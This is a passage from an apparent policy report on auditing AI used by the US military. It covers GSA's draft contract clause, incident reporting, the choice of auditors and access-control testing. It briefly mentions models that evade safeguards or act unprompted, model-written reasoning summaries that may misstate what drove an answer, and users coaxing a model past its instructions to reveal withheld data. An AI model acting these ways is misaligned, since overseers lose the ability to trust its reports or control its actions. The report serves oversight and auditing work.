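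The June revision keeps the government's right to test without warning. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that the government would have to reveal its benchmarks only when it cites bias in the AI to justify action against the contractor. The Business Software Alliance objects to "undisclosed, bespoke government standards" and prefers widely available methods. The objection has some merit, because a secret test can be flawed and a vendor facing termination should be able to check how it was scored. But developers can train on a public benchmark, even by accident, and a high score then shows little about how the system handles new questions. Disclosure after an adverse finding seems a reasonable compromise, although the government could no longer rely on the disclosed questions for later tests.

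The March draft does not settle who pays for the computing time, which becomes expensive over many thousands of questions. It also does not protect testers who try to break the safeguards. Many vendors' usage rules forbid this, and an automatic abuse filter could suspend the tester's account during a test. A contract should exempt authorised tests from those rules and include a fixed amount of test use in the price. Without a testing term, the buyer depends on the vendor's ordinary licence, and some commercial licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results.

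### Logs

An auditor needs records of what the vendor's people did and what the system did. If the contract doesn't specify what to record and how long to keep it, the vendor decides, and an auditor who arrives eight months after an incident may find no records left.

Paragraph (d)(4)(ii) of the March draft requires "eyes off" handling by vendor staff, who may look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The vendor must keep each access to the minimum, log and justify it, and make the log "visible to the Government". The log requirement may be the most valuable one in the draft, because an auditor could use it to find an engineer who opened an officer's conversation and ask for the support request that justified it.

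The June version replaces this with specific technical controls. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists automated processing without human review, barriers that stop staff from viewing the data, encryption, and audit logs that track processing without capturing the data itself. These controls should prevent more snooping than the March wording would. But the list does not include a right for the government to see the log, so a buyer who borrows the June text should make sure the contract grants one.

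The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says that the controls make no sense for consultants, who have to read a model's answers to do their work, and that logging every use of a chatbot would be unworkable. Both objections seem right for a firm that uses a chatbot to help draft a report, but they don't justify exempting a company that hosts the model for a military headquarters.

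Paragraph (e)(3) of the March draft requires the system to summarise its intermediate steps, record which model handled the request and why, and identify the sources it retrieved, with links and relevant excerpts. Pullin and colleagues report that the June version still requires a traceable record. In the collapsed bridge case, that record would show whether the application had retrieved the old survey or the new one. The summary of the model's reasoning deserves less trust than the retrieval record because, if the model writes it, it may omit whatever actually produced the answer.

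Both versions also give the government ownership of many of these logs, because they define the system's outputs to include metadata and logs. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wants contractors to keep security logs, usage metrics and platform metadata that contain no government data. An auditor would want some of those records, such as a note that an engineer logged in on Tuesday. A contract can avoid this dispute by giving the government a copy of every access record, whoever owns it.

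Both versions require the vendor to delete all government data at the end of the contract. Read literally, this includes the logs, because the government owns them. The buyer should export the logs before they are deleted or direct the vendor in writing to preserve them.

### Notice of changes

A change notice is useful only if it arrives before the change and covers everything that could alter an answer. A new model is the obvious case, but a rewritten standing instruction or a stricter filter can matter as much. Buyers without such a term tend to learn about changes from puzzled users. Paragraph (h) of the March draft sets these periods:

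- Before the vendor withdraws a model, the government gets access to the successor alongside it for 30 days if the new version is major and 15 days if it is minor.
- The contractor gives 30 days' notice before a planned material change to the AI systems it has disclosed.
- It gives 30 days' notice before adding a supplier or materially changing an existing one.
- It reports within seven days of identifying a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the answers less accurate.

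The contractor has to make only a "reasonable effort" to provide the trial of the successor model. The draft also does not define "major" and "minor" revisions, so a vendor could call a large revision minor and halve the time for testing. According to Letson and colleagues, the June version requires the contractor to give 30 days' notice before replacing any model and to provide a minimum period of access to both the old and new models. Notices must describe the change, its drawbacks, how the vendor evaluated it and how to reverse it. Emergency changes need immediate notice.

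Hegseth's order gives the military 30 days from a new model's public release to field it, and a full trial takes up that entire period if the vendor opens access on release day. The military can still follow both rules by starting to use the new model on day ten while the old one remains available in case something goes wrong.

Contractors say they often learn of a developer's changes from its release notes, if at all. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement therefore wants them to report only what they know or could reasonably discover. ACT (2026), which speaks for smaller technology firms, wants a risk-based test of "material change". These are sensible limits for a reseller, but a company that hosts a model knows when it replaces that model and can often keep the old version running.

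Military buyers should ask the host for the right to stay on a version they have tested, at least for a fixed period. If the host only gives notice of updates, the buyer learns when its test results will go out of date but can't keep using the version it tested. The buyer still needs that notice to know when to retest.

### Incident reports

If a contract sets no deadline for reporting a breach, the vendor can investigate, consult its lawyers and prepare a press statement before it tells the customer. OpenAI, for example, was late in notifying Australia over the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A military that does not know about a breach cannot change the passwords or warn the units that rely on the system.

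Paragraph (e)(4) of the March draft requires the contractor to give notice within 72 hours of discovering a "confirmed or suspected" incident, then daily updates until it resolves the incident. The first notice must describe, as far as the contractor knows, the nature of the incident, the data at risk, the immediate response, how long a full solution should take and how the contractor will prevent a repeat. The contractor must also preserve the relevant logs and forensic copies for at least 90 days.

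The June wording, as quoted by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, refers to "any incident" and no longer mentions suspected ones. A cautious vendor would probably report a suspicion anyway, but another could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended. Buyers should keep the March wording, which covered suspected incidents. They should also start the reporting period when any company in the supply chain finds the problem. Otherwise, a subcontractor's discovery may take a fortnight to reach the company that has to report it.

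Contractors complain that they already report cyber incidents under several other rules, including a DFARS clause with its own 72-hour limit. A single report that satisfies all of them would be better for everybody. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says that the draft does not define an incident specific to AI. The draft borrows a legal definition from information security, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems, and breaches of law or security policy. That definition may not cover a model that starts to give wrong map coordinates after an update, or one that takes an action nobody asked for. A military contract should list such events, with examples from the system's use.

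Ninety days is also a rather short time to keep evidence for an audit. Investigators may need that long to agree on who has the right clearance, so the contract should require the vendor to keep the evidence until the government agrees that it can be discarded.

### Remedies

These rights need a consequence the buyer could realistically impose. The March draft lets the government suspend use of the system until the contractor has dealt with performance problems. It also makes the contractor pay reasonable decommissioning costs, but only if the agency terminates the contract for breaching the draft's political neutrality and truthfulness principles. A vendor would not owe those costs just for hiding its access logs.

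The June version softens even this. The government must give written notice and a chance to fix the problem, and the contracting officer must cap the costs at a percentage of the contract's value. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asks for a fixed repair period, such as 30 or 60 days. That is reasonable for a biased answer but far too long for an open security hole.

Suspension is a poor threat when soldiers rely on the tool, because it hurts them before it hurts the vendor. Smaller penalties are more credible. The contract can make the monthly log a deliverable and withhold part of the fee until it arrives, or require the vendor to restore the previous version at its own expense. It can also count a missed incident deadline against the vendor at renewal. Without specific remedies, the buyer can only complain or end the contract, and most buyers will complain.

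The June version would also require contractors to report any known breach of the clause within 72 hours. Suppliers object that this would include trivial paperwork errors. A buyer could apply the 72-hour deadline only to breaches that affect security, logs or test results, and accept a monthly list of minor ones.

### When the clause would bind a military order

The June publication did not put the clause into force. GSA says in the official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that it is gathering feedback before future action, such as a deviation (a departure from its standard procurement rules) or a formal rulemaking. Until then, the draft binds only parties who choose to copy it. One prediction about its timing has already been wrong: the law firm Bradley (2026) told contractors in April that the policy debate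 was largely over and that they would soon have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts, but GSA published the rewrite two months later.

Even if finalised, the clause would cover only part of the military's AI. The March draft defines "Government" as any entity authorised to buy through GSA, which includes the armed forces. The clause would therefore apply to military orders placed through a GSA contract that contains it. Letson and colleagues expect the June version to apply across GSA's governmentwide contracts, which other agencies can use. It would not cover the Pentagon's own contracts and other transaction agreements, including the $200 million deals of July 2025, unless the parties copied the terms.

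The June version also covers only large language models that process government data, whereas the March draft applied to AI in general. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage would probably fall outside it, as would a language model that is in a common commercial product or is "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase. The chatbot that GSA's maintenance-software vendor supplied as an extra seems to fit the second exception well. A vendor of command-and-control software might claim the same exception for its chat window, but a headquarters that relied on the answers would have good reason to disagree.

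An individual order can change the terms again. Under the March draft, the parties to an order could revise the paragraphs on staff access and change notices, but not those on documents, incident reports or government testing. Pullin and colleagues say the June version requires the contracting officer to authorise any adjustment in writing. An auditor should ask for these authorisations at the start, because they show which rights the buyer has given up.

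Legal summaries can't replace the signed text, because they can disagree about what a clause contains. The March draft barred systems from refusing requests on the basis of a vendor's discretionary policies. Letson and colleagues list that ban among the provisions that survived in June, but Pullin and colleagues say that GSA removed it, as does *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

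### Other American rules, and the British approach

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 sets rules for how federal agencies buy AI. It calls for contract terms on data ownership, performance monitoring and notice of new AI features, and it bars vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It does not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks, command and control, and weapons. An auditor can therefore rely on it for the Pentagon's office software but not for a targeting tool.

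Congress's defence act for 2026 does cover those systems. Section 1533 sets the June 2027 deadline for a framework to assess AI models. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the Pentagon's AI, and section 1513 calls for physical and cyber security standards that the Pentagon is to apply to AI contractors through its procurement rules. These sections place duties on the Pentagon, so a vendor has little to comply with until the standards appear in its contract.

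The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October, would put more of the burden on vendors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Subject to other conditions, companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report who has access to their model weights and training, and describe their security measures and any sabotage or unauthorised access. They would also have to disclose cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt, which partly supplies the definition of an AI incident that GSA's draft lacks.

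Each company would have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour. The seven days would start when the company discovers that the problem is material, so a slow internal review could delay the report. The threshold would also exclude smaller firms, even one that controls a crucial part of a weapon. The reports would go to the department, so a programme office would still need a way to see them.

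The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), a related House text filed in June for the 2027 defence act, is much weaker. It proposes guidance on insider threats and espionage for any contractor that runs AI for the Pentagon and has access to the underlying systems. It has no $100 million threshold, but it expressly lets companies ignore the guidance. An auditor should check the enacted text of the 2027 act before citing either proposal.

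In Britain, the Ministry of Defence places duties on the buyer through JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an internal directive published in November 2024. It makes named senior people responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI, and teams are expected to manage the risks throughout a system's life. A project team has to justify the system to its own superiors, which gives it a strong reason to demand evidence from the supplier. But the directive does not bind a company on its own. If the contract omits the logs and test results, the British official still has to explain the system without a right to see that evidence. GSA's draft would give the American official more rights but does not make a named senior person answer for using them. A buyer would do well to combine the two approaches and name the official who must read whatever the vendor sends.

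### Wording to ask for

The wording below is a starting point for a contracting officer and a lawyer. Where GSA's drafts set a time period that seems workable, the wording uses it.

| Right | Sample wording in plain English | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | "Before first use, and after every change, you will give us a list of all models, hosts and subcontractors, with known faults and test results. Auditors we appoint may read everything." | Compare the list with the system that is running |
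| Withheld documents | "If you withhold a document, you will name it, give your reason and let a cleared auditor read it under agreed controls." | See whether the vendor is using trade secrecy to hide poor results |
| Test access | "We may test the live system at any time with our own questions, including attempts to defeat its safeguards. You will not train on the questions or suspend our testers." | Measure performance on held-out test data |
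| Staff access log | "You will record every occasion on which your staff or suppliers access our data or change the system, with the reason. We will receive a copy each month." | Match each access to a support request |
| System log | "For each answer, the system will record the model version, the standing instructions and the sources it retrieved. We may export these records at any time, and you will not delete them without our written consent." | Reconstruct a wrong answer |
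| Notice of changes | "You will tell us 30 days before you change the model, instructions, filters, host or suppliers. In an emergency, you will tell us at once." | Decide which tests to repeat |
| Old version | "You will keep the current version available for at least 30 days after giving us its successor, however small you consider the change." | Run the same tests on both versions |
| Incident reports | "You will report any confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours of its discovery by you or any supplier. Incidents include harmful errors and actions that nobody requested. You will keep the evidence until we release it." | Compare the time of discovery in the logs with the time of the report |
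| Supply chain | "You will obtain the same rights for us from every company that trains, hosts or configures the system, or tell us before award which company refused." | Find the missing rights while the buyer can still choose another vendor |
| Remedies | "If you miss a log, notice or report, we may withhold the agreed part of your fee. If a change makes the system worse, you will restore the previous version at your own expense." | Confirm that the programme office used its powers after a breach |

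## Choosing the auditor and protecting the vendor's secrets

A right to send in an auditor is of little use until the buyer finds a capable one. In the United States, at least nine kinds of organization could attempt the job, but each falls short in some way. The auditor needs to understand machine learning, have no stake in a favorable result, hold security clearances, and be able to get records from people who don't want to share them. Its source of funding also matters, because whoever pays for an audit can usually withdraw the money.

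| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Clearance | Power to compel | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme's own engineers | Know the system best, but AI expertise varies | Weak | Usually | Only what the contract gives | The programme |
| Authorising official | Good on network security, less so on model behaviour | Moderate | Yes | Can refuse to let the system run | The armed service or agency |
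| Operational test office | Good on realistic trials, but short of staff | Strong in law, weaker in budget | Yes | Legal access to the Pentagon's own records | The Pentagon |
| AI office | AI specialists | Weak, since it fields AI itself | Yes | Mostly policy and persuasion | The Pentagon |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Good on testing models | Outside the Pentagon | Varies | None, since developers take part voluntarily | The Commerce Department |
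| Inspector general | Good on records and management | Strong, with some limits on secret matters | Yes | Can subpoena documents | Congress, through a separate budget |
| GAO | Good on contracts and management | Strongest, since it works for Congress | Some staff | Legal access to agency records and some contractors' | Congress |
| Federally funded research centres | Often good | Moderate | Yes | Only what their sponsor can obtain | Mostly the Pentagon |
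| Private auditors | Varies widely | Depends on who hires them | Few | Only what the contract gives | The vendor or the buyer |

A programme manager can't hire every auditor in the table. GAO and the inspector general choose their own subjects or take them from Congress, so their audits tend to come late and may never cover a particular system.

### The people closest to the system

The programme's engineers should do most of the routine checking, because they are there every day. They can rerun a set of questions after an update or read the monthly access log without needing the system explained. But their manager wants the system in service, and the engineers may know little about machine learning. The Pentagon can't easily count the people it has who do. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO recommended putting someone in charge of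 defining and identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce, and has now asked Congress to enforce this and other unfinished recommendations.

Officials don't always know whether their own AI system will be monitored. For a report of 14 October 2026, GAO surveyed officials about ten AI projects, whose tasks included identifying targets and processing surveillance. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had reported by February. Still, a programme that hasn't decided whether to monitor its system is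 unlikely to have arranged to keep logs for an auditor.

The authorising official's staff mostly look for security weaknesses, but the official can refuse to sign without an audit by someone who would notice a model misreading map coordinates. This is probably the best use of that power.

### The Pentagon's AI office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has the expertise to audit military AI, but its goal of speeding up adoption makes it poorly placed to judge whether a system was developed too quickly. It has AI specialists and leads on AI policy for the whole Pentagon, including "responsible AI", the department's term for AI that is lawful and trustworthy. However, its web page, *Organization*, gives its mission as "accelerating" the adoption of AI. The CDAO also lists among its achievements Swarm Forge, a project with US Special Operations Command that takes new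 drone capabilities from development to use in 90 days.

It also has few people for the job. The Responsible AI Division, which handles trustworthiness for the office, had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), which describes GAO's October findings. That is one person for every 126 reported uses. The division is meant to supply guidance and tools for the armed services and agencies to apply, not to audit each use itself. But 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026, and the working council where the services compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

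The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should address the division's staffing and give the council a charter. But the division may not get more staff soon, because officials also said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. A buyer who needs an audit this year should assume that the division can offer little more than advice.

The standard the division applies has also changed. According to GAO, Hegseth's January strategy redefined responsible AI to include using models free from vendors' usage rules that might limit lawful military applications. An auditor who measures a system against "responsible AI" therefore has to state which document's definition they are using.

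The restructuring began in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the AI office from directly under the Deputy Secretary of Defense to under its research and engineering chief. Supporters expected closer links between research and deployment. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion" and quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of a predecessor office, who thought it signaled to the force that AI wasn't a priority. The new reporting line matters more for an audit than the office's status does, because the office now reports to an official whose own job is to develop and field technology.

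The office's role was unclear even before the move. In November 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the directive defining the office's responsibilities, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of people to publish policy. DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) recommended a plan to carry out the office's AI strategy, which the office completed before the evaluation was published. It also recommended issuing the directive and a detailed instruction to accompany it, and that recommendation stayed open. The directive has evidently appeared since, because GAO cites it in the October 2026 report. But GAO also repeated an older request that the Pentagon spell out which organisations do what in AI, so the directive can't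 have settled every question about roles.

### The operational test office

On paper, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the best auditor inside the Pentagon. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, and made it report to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Its staff are used to checking whether a system works for tired soldiers in bad weather, which AI developers seldom have to show.

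In May 2025 Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing office, which he said would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. Sources differ on how many civilian staff the office had before the order. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, while the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. A defence official quoted in Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* counted 82 civilians at work. The order left 30 posts. By January 2026 there were 45, about half the number of civilians who had been working there before the cuts.

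The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some of that drop was not due to the cuts, since some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes each than before, some in fields they didn't know, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults had grown. GAO did not identify any such weapon. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times, although the office set up new units for cyber and space.

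The military also gets much of its AI through routes that the test office barely watches. In February 2026, the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier" pathway, a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding. The office's staff worried that the armed services might use this pathway to avoid legally required tests. A chatbot rented as a service may not be on the list, so a buyer should check whether the test office will look at it.

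Congress has tried to reverse some of the damage. Section 904 of the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. In an August letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and pointed out that it had still not sent Congress an analysis of the cuts. Both are Democrats who oppose the reorganisation, but GAO's staffing figures support their main complaint.

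### Watchdogs that can demand records

The inspector general can subpoena a vendor's documents, but the Secretary can block an inquiry into certain secret matters, such as operational plans. The Secretary must then explain the decision to Congress. More often, the inspector general is limited by a lack of skill. The 2024 evaluation was meant to cover how the AI office buys and develops AI, as well as its policies. The inspector general dropped the part on buying after finding the policies unfinished, and said only that a future evaluation was possible. Because the inspector general didn't examine purchased systems, the evaluation isn't evidence about them.

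GAO is more independent of the Pentagon than any other candidate, and its April 2026 study shows how much it can learn from contracts and interviews. It has less experience examining the inner workings of models. Its plan for 2027 to 2032 makes AI oversight a priority and promises quicker hiring of AI and data specialists, according to FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*, but its IT unit has lost many people. A news item in Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions* reports that President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information and to work with it on those requests. If that includes GAO's requests, vendors may take longer to answer them.

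### Research centres, the Commerce Department and private firms

Federally funded research centres are non-profit organisations that work for a government sponsor and may not compete with industry for ordinary contracts, so vendors can show them proprietary material with less fear of helping a rival. The centres employ scientists with security clearances and can often pay better than the civil service. But they depend on the sponsor. One of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses, supported the test office until Hegseth's order ended that support. The office's staff then lost access to the institute's central store of test data for about two months. A buyer that uses such a centre should keep its own copy of the results.

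The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, tests commercial models with developers that agree to take part, much as the UK AI Security Institute does. The Center is a good choice for examining a model that several programmes share, but it can't force a developer to cooperate and won't normally know what a military headquarters connects to the model.

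Private auditors include some of the people who know most about how models misbehave. But few have the clearances to work on a secret network, and the quality of their work varies because auditing AI, unlike auditing company accounts, requires no licence. A buyer should ask for a report from an earlier audit, with names removed if necessary, and check whether it records any failures.

A team is probably the most sensible choice for auditing a targeting tool. A research centre or private firm would do the technical inspection, and the test office, if the system is on its list, would decide what to test and be responsible for the findings. The authorising official wouldn't sign until the report arrived, and the programme's engineers would repeat the less demanding checks after each update. The engineers can test an office chatbot themselves, provided someone outside the programme picks some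 of the questions and reviews the failures.

### Inspecting without carrying secrets away

There are practical ways to address the vendor's objection that an inspection might leak its secrets. Most of them limit how deeply the auditor can look or make it harder for another auditor to repeat the work and confirm the result.

The easiest arrangement to negotiate is a visit to the vendor's premises. The auditor reads code, internal test results and access records on the vendor's machines, and takes away only agreed notes. The audit can go very deep because the engineers who built the system are nearby and can explain an odd result in minutes. Because the vendor controls the machines, auditors have to confirm that the version they are examining is the one the military uses. The most realistic tests use classified questions, so the auditor can run them only if the vendor has a cleared site. The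 contract should require the vendor to preserve the exact version, the settings and the auditor's test programs so that someone can repeat the work.

A sealed computing environment suits secrets on both sides. It works roughly like this:

- The government or a research centre prepares computers with no outside connection, in a room approved for classified work.
- The vendor loads the model, and both sides record a digital fingerprint of the files, which would change if anyone altered them.
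- The auditor brings in test questions and analysis tools, and every command goes into a log.
- A reviewer checks each result before it leaves the room, removing anything that would reveal the weights or classified data.
- The vendor watches the deletion of its files, or leaves an encrypted copy that nobody can open alone.

Without the encrypted copy, a second auditor has nothing to test and can't reproduce the results. The vendor may want two keys, one for each side, which seems a reasonable concession. Practical problems also limit the audit's depth. The room may have too little computing power for a large model, and an auditor who finds that a tool is missing may wait a week for permission to bring it in. The model also runs apart from its usual data platform, so the audit won't reveal faults in permissions or record retrieval unless the team copies those parts too.

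Who conducts the audit matters more than where it takes place. Government employees already face criminal penalties for leaking trade secrets. Outsiders need a non-disclosure agreement that names the protected material, limits what they may keep and bars them from working on a competing product for a set period. The agreement should also state that they may report dangers they find to the government, including the inspector general and Congress, so that the vendor could not use it to silence them. Requiring auditors to have a clearance and no ties to the vendor's competitors leaves far fewer candidates, and sometimes the best expert on a problem won't qualify. That person can still design a test on unclassified data for a cleared colleague to run.

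The auditor should write two versions of the report. The full version, with code extracts and classified details, goes to the few people who have to fix the faults. A shorter one goes to other programme offices, overseers and, where possible, the public. The vendor should be able to mark trade secrets in the draft but not to edit the findings. If the vendor and the auditor disagree about a passage, an official outside the programme should decide. The short version should always give the number of serious faults and how many remain open, because neither figure reveals how the model works.

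The government can still withdraw the short version after publishing it. The test office published unclassified annual reports for years, but by the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed them all from its public website, and reading them now requires a Pentagon access card. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed picture of military weaknesses. That worry has some basis, since facts that are harmless separately can be harmful together. But the law requires an unclassified version that needs no safeguarding, and Congress uses these reports to decide what to fund. A contract should name the recipients of the short report, so that they have their own copies if it is taken offline.

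### Would the buyer see an outside audit?

Outsiders may end up auditing AI companies regardless of what the military does. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could learn things about a model's training that no military tester would. But they would see the model before a platform company connects it to the Pentagon's data and adds its own instructions. The Pentagon would also need the developer's agreement to read their findings. It buys directly from OpenAI, so it could require that access in the next contract.

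The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but it is voluntary, as the Associated Press and others reported, and nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection, which are on the Pentagon's classified list, did not sign. If the external auditor reports to a company's board, as seems likely, a military customer would again have to ask for a copy of the audit. It should also ask what the auditor examined, because a company can pass an audit of whether it follows its own procedures even if its model gives wrong answers about bridges.

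State law gives the buyer a little more information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to what extent outside evaluators helped assess them. The Pentagon can read these documents, but developers may black out trade secrets, and the act as passed in 2025 doesn't require an outside audit. Under any state audit law, including Illinois's, a military buyer should find out who receives the full report. If only the developer and a state office receive it, the buyer needs a contract term to get it. A report on catastrophic risk still won't cover whether a particular targeting tool works.

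### Money, leaks and delay

As critics of private audits point out, an auditor who depends on the vendor's fee has an incentive to be lenient, and a code of ethics won't remove that incentive. It helps if the vendor pays into a fund while the government picks the auditor, fixes the fee in advance and receives the report at the same time as the vendor. Britain did something similar with the Huawei-funded centre that inspected the company's code under government oversight. Appointing the auditor for several years also helps, because the auditor then doesn't have to please anyone to be rehired the next year.

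Even a publicly funded auditor can depend on the agency it audits. The Pentagon pays for the test office that judges its weapons, and the office's staff have seen how quickly a Secretary can cut it. GAO is safer from the Pentagon because Congress pays for it. That is a good argument for giving GAO more technical staff, even if it inspects only a few systems a year.

Vendors also say that every auditor is one more person who could leak or lose their secrets. That is a good reason to keep the team small and bar it from copying the weights. But a few auditors who spend a fortnight in a sealed room, with every command logged, add much less risk than a subcontractor who already has administrator access all year. The audit may even lower the total risk if it finds accounts that nobody needs any more.

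Delay is the hardest objection to answer in full, because a thorough inspection takes longer than Hegseth's 30 days. Some of this delay is avoidable. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon's policies call for involving testers in planning purchases and for testing in repeated rounds, so that testers find faults while the design can still change. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations and partly accepted five. By August 2026 it and the armed services had not addressed any of them, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Programmes that use the same model can also save time by sharing an audit of it and separately checking the data and permissions that differ.

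Some delay will remain, and the buyer has to decide which tools must wait for the audit. A summarising tool can go into limited use while the audit continues, provided a named official can switch it off. A tool that proposes targets should wait until the audit is finished. Either way, the buyer should choose the auditor, arrange its clearances and find a room for the inspection before signing the contract, because doing so afterwards can easily take longer than the inspection itself.

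## Auditing who can see, change or switch off the system

Once the auditor has a clearance and somewhere to work, access control is a good place to start, because anyone with unnoticed access could change the system after the other checks. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine which person or program may see, use or change what. Auditors understand it better than any other part of an AI system. Banks and hospitals have tested it for decades, and most of the work requires no knowledge of neural networks.

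### Accounts and rules

The auditor first lists every account that can reach the system. An export from the central staff directory covers most human logins but misses many other accounts. Databases, cloud consoles and individual applications often keep their own accounts. Programs have service accounts, which let an application fetch records from the data platform without a person logging in. These often have broad permissions and passwords unchanged since installation. The vendor's staff may have access through named accounts, a shared support login or the cloud host's administrator tools. Most systems also have an emergency account for when the normal login fails.

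For each account, the auditor records who owns it, who employs that person, what the account is for, what it can do and when it was last used. The buyer should disable any account that nobody claims. The auditor then checks the logs for any account that was active in the past 90 days but is missing from the list. This finds accounts that the administrators forgot and sometimes accounts they deliberately left out. A personal AI agent using a contractor's credentials, which WIRED alleged happened in the Accenture case, would appear under the contractor's name, so to find one the auditor also has to check which machines and programs each account connects from.

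The auditor also needs the access rules as they stand in the live system. A design document records what was intended and may be out of date, so the auditor should ask for an export of the permission settings and watch an administrator make it. The export has to cover group memberships and the default when no rule applies. If the default is to allow access, every new kind of data is open to everybody until someone restricts it. Permissions also build up over time, since an officer who moves from logistics to intelligence gets new ones and tends to keep the old ones.

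The auditor can't judge the access settings without a statement of who should see what, and the buyer may never have written one. The headquarters has to write it, because a vendor can't decide whether a supply clerk may read informants' reports.

If the system uses a language model, the data platform has to withhold those reports before the model receives a clerk's question. A developer can use standing instructions to tell the model not to reveal them to clerks, and this will probably work in a demonstration. But if the application sends a report to the model along with the question, a persistent clerk can often get the model to reveal it. The auditor should therefore read the full text that reaches the model as well as the answer on the screen.

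### Testing all 480 pairs

Suppose the headquarters has 12 roles, from supply clerk to intelligence chief, and sorts its data into 40 categories. That makes 480 pairs of a role and a category. The staff decide the system should allow 90 of them and refuse the other 390.

The auditor creates a test account for each role and puts a harmless marker record containing a nonsense word in each category, such as a survey of a bridge that doesn't exist. A script logs in as each role, requests each marker and notes whether the nonsense word comes back. It should make the request through the chat window, the search page and the programming interface underneath them, because the programming interface can still return a record when the screen hides the button for requesting it.

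If 89 of the 90 permitted requests succeed and the system refuses 387 of the 390 forbidden ones, it has handled 476 of the 480 pairs correctly. That is over 99%, a figure the vendor might well advertise, but the three forbidden requests that succeeded matter more. If all three involve the maintenance contractor's role and intelligence data, the cause is probably a single wrong group membership, which an administrator can fix in minutes. The auditor should then search the logs for anyone who used that access. The auditor should also look into the one permitted request that failed, because the same kind of fault could prevent the officer who needs the newer bridge survey from seeing it.

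Testing all 390 forbidden pairs is better than testing a sample. An auditor who tried a random 40 would have about a 72% chance of missing all three leaks, and with the script, testing the full set takes little more work. Users may also be able to change, export and delete records, and testing those actions as well as reading brings the total to 1,920 tests. Some people hold two roles at once. There are 66 possible pairs of roles, but the auditor can limit testing to the pairs that real people hold. The programme's engineers can run the script again after every update.

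The script works only if the labels are right. A secret report mislabeled as "weather" will pass every test, so a cleared reviewer should check the labels on a sample of real records. The script also won't detect when the model combines several permitted records into a conclusion that the user should not have.

### Six missing log entries

The auditor next tests whether the audit log is complete. The auditor carries out 200 actions without warning the people who run it, and notes the exact time of each one. They include logins, refused requests, bulk exports, permission changes and questions in the chat window, and 20 of them come from vendor administrator accounts. The buyer's copy of the log contains 194 of the 200 actions.

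That is 97%. If the losses were random and the planted actions resembled ordinary use, the true loss rate is probably between 1.4% and 6.4% (95% confidence interval). But random loss is one of the more harmless explanations, so the auditor should check whether the six lost actions have anything in common.

| What the missing six share | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
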